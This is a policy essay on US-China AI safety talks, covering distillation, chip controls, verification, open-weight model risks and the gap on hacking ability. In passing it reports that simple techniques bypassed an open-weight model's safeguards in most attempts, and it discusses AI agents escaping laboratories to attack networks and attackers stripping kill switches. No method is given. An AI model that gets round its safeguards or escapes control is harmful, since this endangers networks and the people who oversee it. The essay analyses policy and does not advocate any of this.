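The worry about leaks is reasonable for hacking tests, which can also serve as training material. Even supporters of talks would exclude some subjects. Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the two sides could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. But he would not let them explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialised knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. He also wants American developers to advise the officials, who might otherwise give away a trade secret without recognising it.

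Distillation is a better source of American know-how for Chinese developers than a meeting of officials. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer's model picks up some of the stronger model's skills, although the developer never sees the stronger model's parameters. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

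According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. In July the US government accused Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. Around the same time, Chinese technology companies refused to meet visiting advisers to Congress (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*).

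The committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation. Its contribution is hard to measure because an outsider cannot easily separate what a model learned from Claude from what it learned elsewhere. Distillation also does not supply chips or engineers. But if the committees are even partly right, the argument about leaks is weaker, because a company that can query an American model millions of times would gain little from learning how American testers count attempts. Distillation is a better reason to refuse Chinese testers special access to closed models than to refuse to share testing methods.

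The United States could also learn from talks with China. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July that talks show Americans where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) quotes her asking whether the United States wants to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good answer to the claim that only China would gain. But Chinese officials can also read her remarks in the South China Morning Post, which will not encourage them to be candid.

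### Is safety an excuse to slow the other side?

American suspicion on this point goes back to the Geneva talks, where the Chinese delegation complained about export controls. Singer thinks Washington should keep rejecting any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would relax those controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Such a deal would be a bad trade because the chips would keep working for years even if the commitments lapsed.

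Singer argues that talks have a better chance now because China has begun to take extreme risks more seriously. He cites Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, whose results Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described as similar to his company's.

In September, Beijing turned down an opportunity to use AI safety against the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a coordinated slowdown in frontier development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Each government suspected that a slowdown would help the other country gain ground, but they can't both be right.

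The Chinese fear is that safety talks are another form of containment. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) traces this fear to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which warned before the talks that they could become a new attempt to contain China's technology. The fear is understandable, because a limit on the most capable models would take effect just as Chinese companies were catching up and would keep them behind.

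Some American statements support this reading. Moolenaar and Garbarino wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in areas such as hacking. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that, for these two congressmen, safety means China being behind. When their committees questioned DoorDash about its use of Chinese models, Chinese industry experts called the inquiry politically motivated and blamed it on American anxiety about losing technological dominance (Global Times, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI*, 2026). They may be right about the motive, but the committees' findings about safeguards could still be correct.

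### Chips and the United Nations

Chinese officials have argued since Geneva that chip controls contradict American talk of cooperation. On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department gave them a new example with a rule that requires foreign data centres serving companies from China and several other countries to identify the people using their chips. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes it as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments. Including Singapore is awkward because it is also the most plausible neutral place to test both countries'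 models.

Export controls do conflict with deeper exchanges, because they determine which researchers may share which tools, but they don't prevent the two countries from warning each other. The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked even though the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War.

Beijing does not seem to have made better chips a condition for talks. The US trade representative said chip controls did not come up at the May summit (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. In July an American official said very few had arrived, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. Beijing may be protecting its own chip industry or holding out for something better than the H200. Either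 way, it does not want these chips enough to make safety promises in exchange.

China also thinks AI governance belongs in wider forums. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 objected to exclusive groups and technological monopolies, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The principled argument for wider forums is that a model from either country can harm people in countries that had no say in its release, as South Korea's banks discovered. China also has a self-interested reason to prefer them, because it can expect more support from developing countries at the United Nations than from Washington in bilateral talks.

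Beijing does not treat the forums as alternatives. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leading AI powers needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, an article in the state-run China Daily (Zhu, 2026). He mentioned development first, and for Beijing that includes access to technology. American officials usually focus on a narrower set of dangers.

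The same article quotes two US-based specialists. Fred Teng, head of the America China Public Affairs Institute, would limit cooperation to shared risks and calls it "responsible self-protection", not a concession. Zhiqun Zhu, a political scientist at Bucknell University, wants the two powers to lead on international rules but thinks agreement on where and how AI may be used would be "a tall order". Singer agrees that some protections must be global, such as better security at biological laboratories, and expects the United States and China to lay the groundwork. The UN's experience with its cyber directory suggests that a large forum can build a list of contacts, but it would be a slow place to negotiate the format of an urgent message between two countries.

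### How much checking does a promise need?

The sceptics' strongest argument is that nobody could check whether a promise was being kept. Kevin Werbach, who supports cooperation, points out in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025) that many dangerous uses of AI have military or intelligence value, so governments would also be tempted to break such a promise. A government that fears criminals with zero-days still wants to find zero-days itself, and he expects neither country to stop looking for them.

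How much a government needs to check the other side's compliance depends on what it loses if the other side cheats. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and pauses development for three months because China has promised to do the same. If China secretly continues at full speed, the lead falls to three months. If the United States instead notifies China about a runaway agent and China never sends such a notice in return, the United States loses very little and may have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding.

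Some commitments also serve the interests of the country making them. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, argued in November that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). He is surely right, so an agreement about accidents needs less trust than one about weapons. But Beijing may worry much less about an agent that escapes from a Chinese laboratory into an American network than about one that escapes into a Chinese network.

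### Does the American lead help?

Bessent doubted in May that there would be any talks if China were ahead. The Cold War offers limited support for the idea that unequal rivals can talk. When Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963, the United States had at least six times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had largely caught up. So a large American lead did not prevent a hotline, but the 1972 agreement shows that the United States could also bargain without such a lead.

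A lead in AI is harder to measure than a lead in warheads. Testers often measure how long ago the best closed models reached the score that the best open-weight models have now. Because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, this lag gives a rough idea of the gap between the countries. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated the lag for general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch researcher Barry, estimates it for hacking, as has Britain's AISI.

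| Measured by | Models and subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, general ability | 4 on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 |

AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models, so by its measure China was catching up at hacking. Barry's figure for a newer model is no smaller than AISI's, but the two figures come from different tests, and the trend is unclear.

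How GLM-5.3 compares with the leading models also depends on the kind of hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 rivals Mythos Preview at building exploits (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model but still short of the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

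Epoch AI compares the average gap it measured to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubled every four months, a leader six months ahead could handle tasks nearly three times as long (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8). These comparisons exclude unreleased models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the gap between the best private models may be wider.

The American lead is probably larger in computing power. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, was still the best one China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported. He was defending his government's policy, though, and Chinese companies have partly made up for the shortage by renting chips abroad, which the new rule is meant to stop. Besides affecting training, the shortage limits how many agents a company can run at once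 and makes its safety testers compete with paying customers for chips.

China has resisted inspection of its nuclear force, which is smaller than America's, but outsiders can already examine its open-weight AI models. Beijing has more reason to be secretive about its chip supplies and unreleased models, but a warning about an accident would not need to include details of either.

If American models usually reach dangerous abilities first, American laboratories will tend to have new kinds of accident first. Washington would then send more warnings than it received, and sceptics could reasonably call this a subsidy to China. But a Chinese laboratory might reach the same point six months later, and an American warning could help it keep one of its AI agents from breaking into an American hospital's computer systems.

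### A released model cannot be recalled

Z.ai could not take back GLM-5.3 if it proved dangerous, because other people already have the weights. They can also rename the model and build it into their own products, which makes it hard to trace. Moolenaar and Garbarino compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to replace, though they admit the equipment was easier to find.

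GLM-5.3's safeguards do not solve the problem. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Outsiders can check the GLM-5.3 result themselves because the model is free to download.

The release of open-weight models limits what the two governments could agree on. A capability threshold would have to apply before a developer published the weights, because testing after release would find a danger too late. Even then, the agreement would not cover developers in third countries. A government could warn of a flaw in an open-weight model but could not make anyone stop using it.

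American companies would also need the warning. Airbnb uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer, so a developer that found a dangerous flaw might not know to contact them. The committees want Americans to build an alternative and keep track of which models companies run. Both steps are sensible, but until they are complete, the companies would benefit from prompt warnings from China.

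Open weights also have defenders. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued at the Paris summit in 2025 that openness makes problems easier to find. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and he expects defences that stop one attack to stop many more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies that a criminal gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fu and Delangue are persuasive about models of ordinary ability, but Papadatos has the better argument about models that can build exploits by themselves, because so few of the flaws already reported have a patch.

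Neither government has a ready answer for open models. China's filing rules apply to public services, not published weights, and the White House's voluntary review reportedly does not yet cover open models. Werbach suggests joint research on "kill switches" and on digital fingerprints that would show which model an attacker had used. Both would be difficult because anyone who can change a model's parameters can try to remove the switch or fingerprint.

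Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Moolenaar and Garbarino see this as a trap for companies that have come to depend on those models. But restrictions would give Beijing something to negotiate with, since it can hardly promise to control a model after it has been widely downloaded.

### Can the talks survive the rest of the relationship?

American officials had hoped for at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi's September visit. They wanted to set up a working group of people with technical knowledge and the authority to negotiate. After many delays, they had to settle for part of the September trade talks, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). The article's title was a little premature, since the two governments announced their channel days later, but the article was right that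 it is difficult to keep AI separate.

Sceptics fear that if Beijing can cancel the talks, Washington will start making concessions to keep them. This has happened with trade. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the US government had halted plans for sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon to avoid upsetting the tariff truce. The November chip rule is evidence against the sceptics' view, because Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington issued it. But relations were good that month, and Beijing had its own reasons to want the meeting.

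Catherine Thorbecke argues that the talks must be kept separate from the economic contest, and that they should aim to show each side enough of the other's fears to prevent "reckless acceleration". She is right about the aim, but the separation will be hard to maintain while trade officials run both. Unofficial talks have lasted longer. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman draws on seven years of them to argue for steady dialogue despite the rivalry. These talks may have survived partly because neither government gains much leverage by cancelling a meeting of scholars.

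Disputes over Taiwan threaten the channel more than tariffs do. Beijing broke off nuclear talks over American arms sales to the island, and it could break off AI talks for the same reason. A misread AI accident would also be most dangerous during a Taiwan crisis, so the two governments could lose the channel when they most needed it.

Most of the other disputes would leave a basic warning line intact:

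| Obstacle | Effect on a warning line | Effect on deeper exchange |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis over Taiwan | Could stop it, if either side refuses to answer | Would probably stop it |
| Collapse of the trade truce | Could stop it while trade officials run the talks | Would probably stop it |
| Fear of leaks | Small, if messages are short | Rules out sharing the best hacking tests |
| Promises that nobody can check | Small, since a victim can compare a notice with its own records | Rules out limits on closed models for now |
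| Chip controls | Mostly resentment | Restrict who can share which tools |
| Distillation | Mostly resentment | Makes access to closed models very hard to defend |
| Open weights | A warning cannot recall the model | Agreements must apply before release |

### Models change faster than agreements

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September that a US-China deal to keep AI under control would be "like a one-page document". The text the two governments published two weeks later was less than a page long. They could write it quickly because they left out the definitions and procedures, which will take longer to write.

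Developers will keep releasing models while officials negotiate. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold talks on AI, and their officials first met on 20 September. Between those dates, Z.ai alone released two leading open-weight models. If officials took a year to agree on a hacking test while developers released a better model every three months, the test would be four models out of date when it took effect. Singer adds that models, unlike cars, keep changing after release, because developers update them and users discover new abilities.

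Delay does the most harm to agreements about a particular ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. By the time American and Chinese officials met in New York, anyone could download a Chinese model that built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview did.
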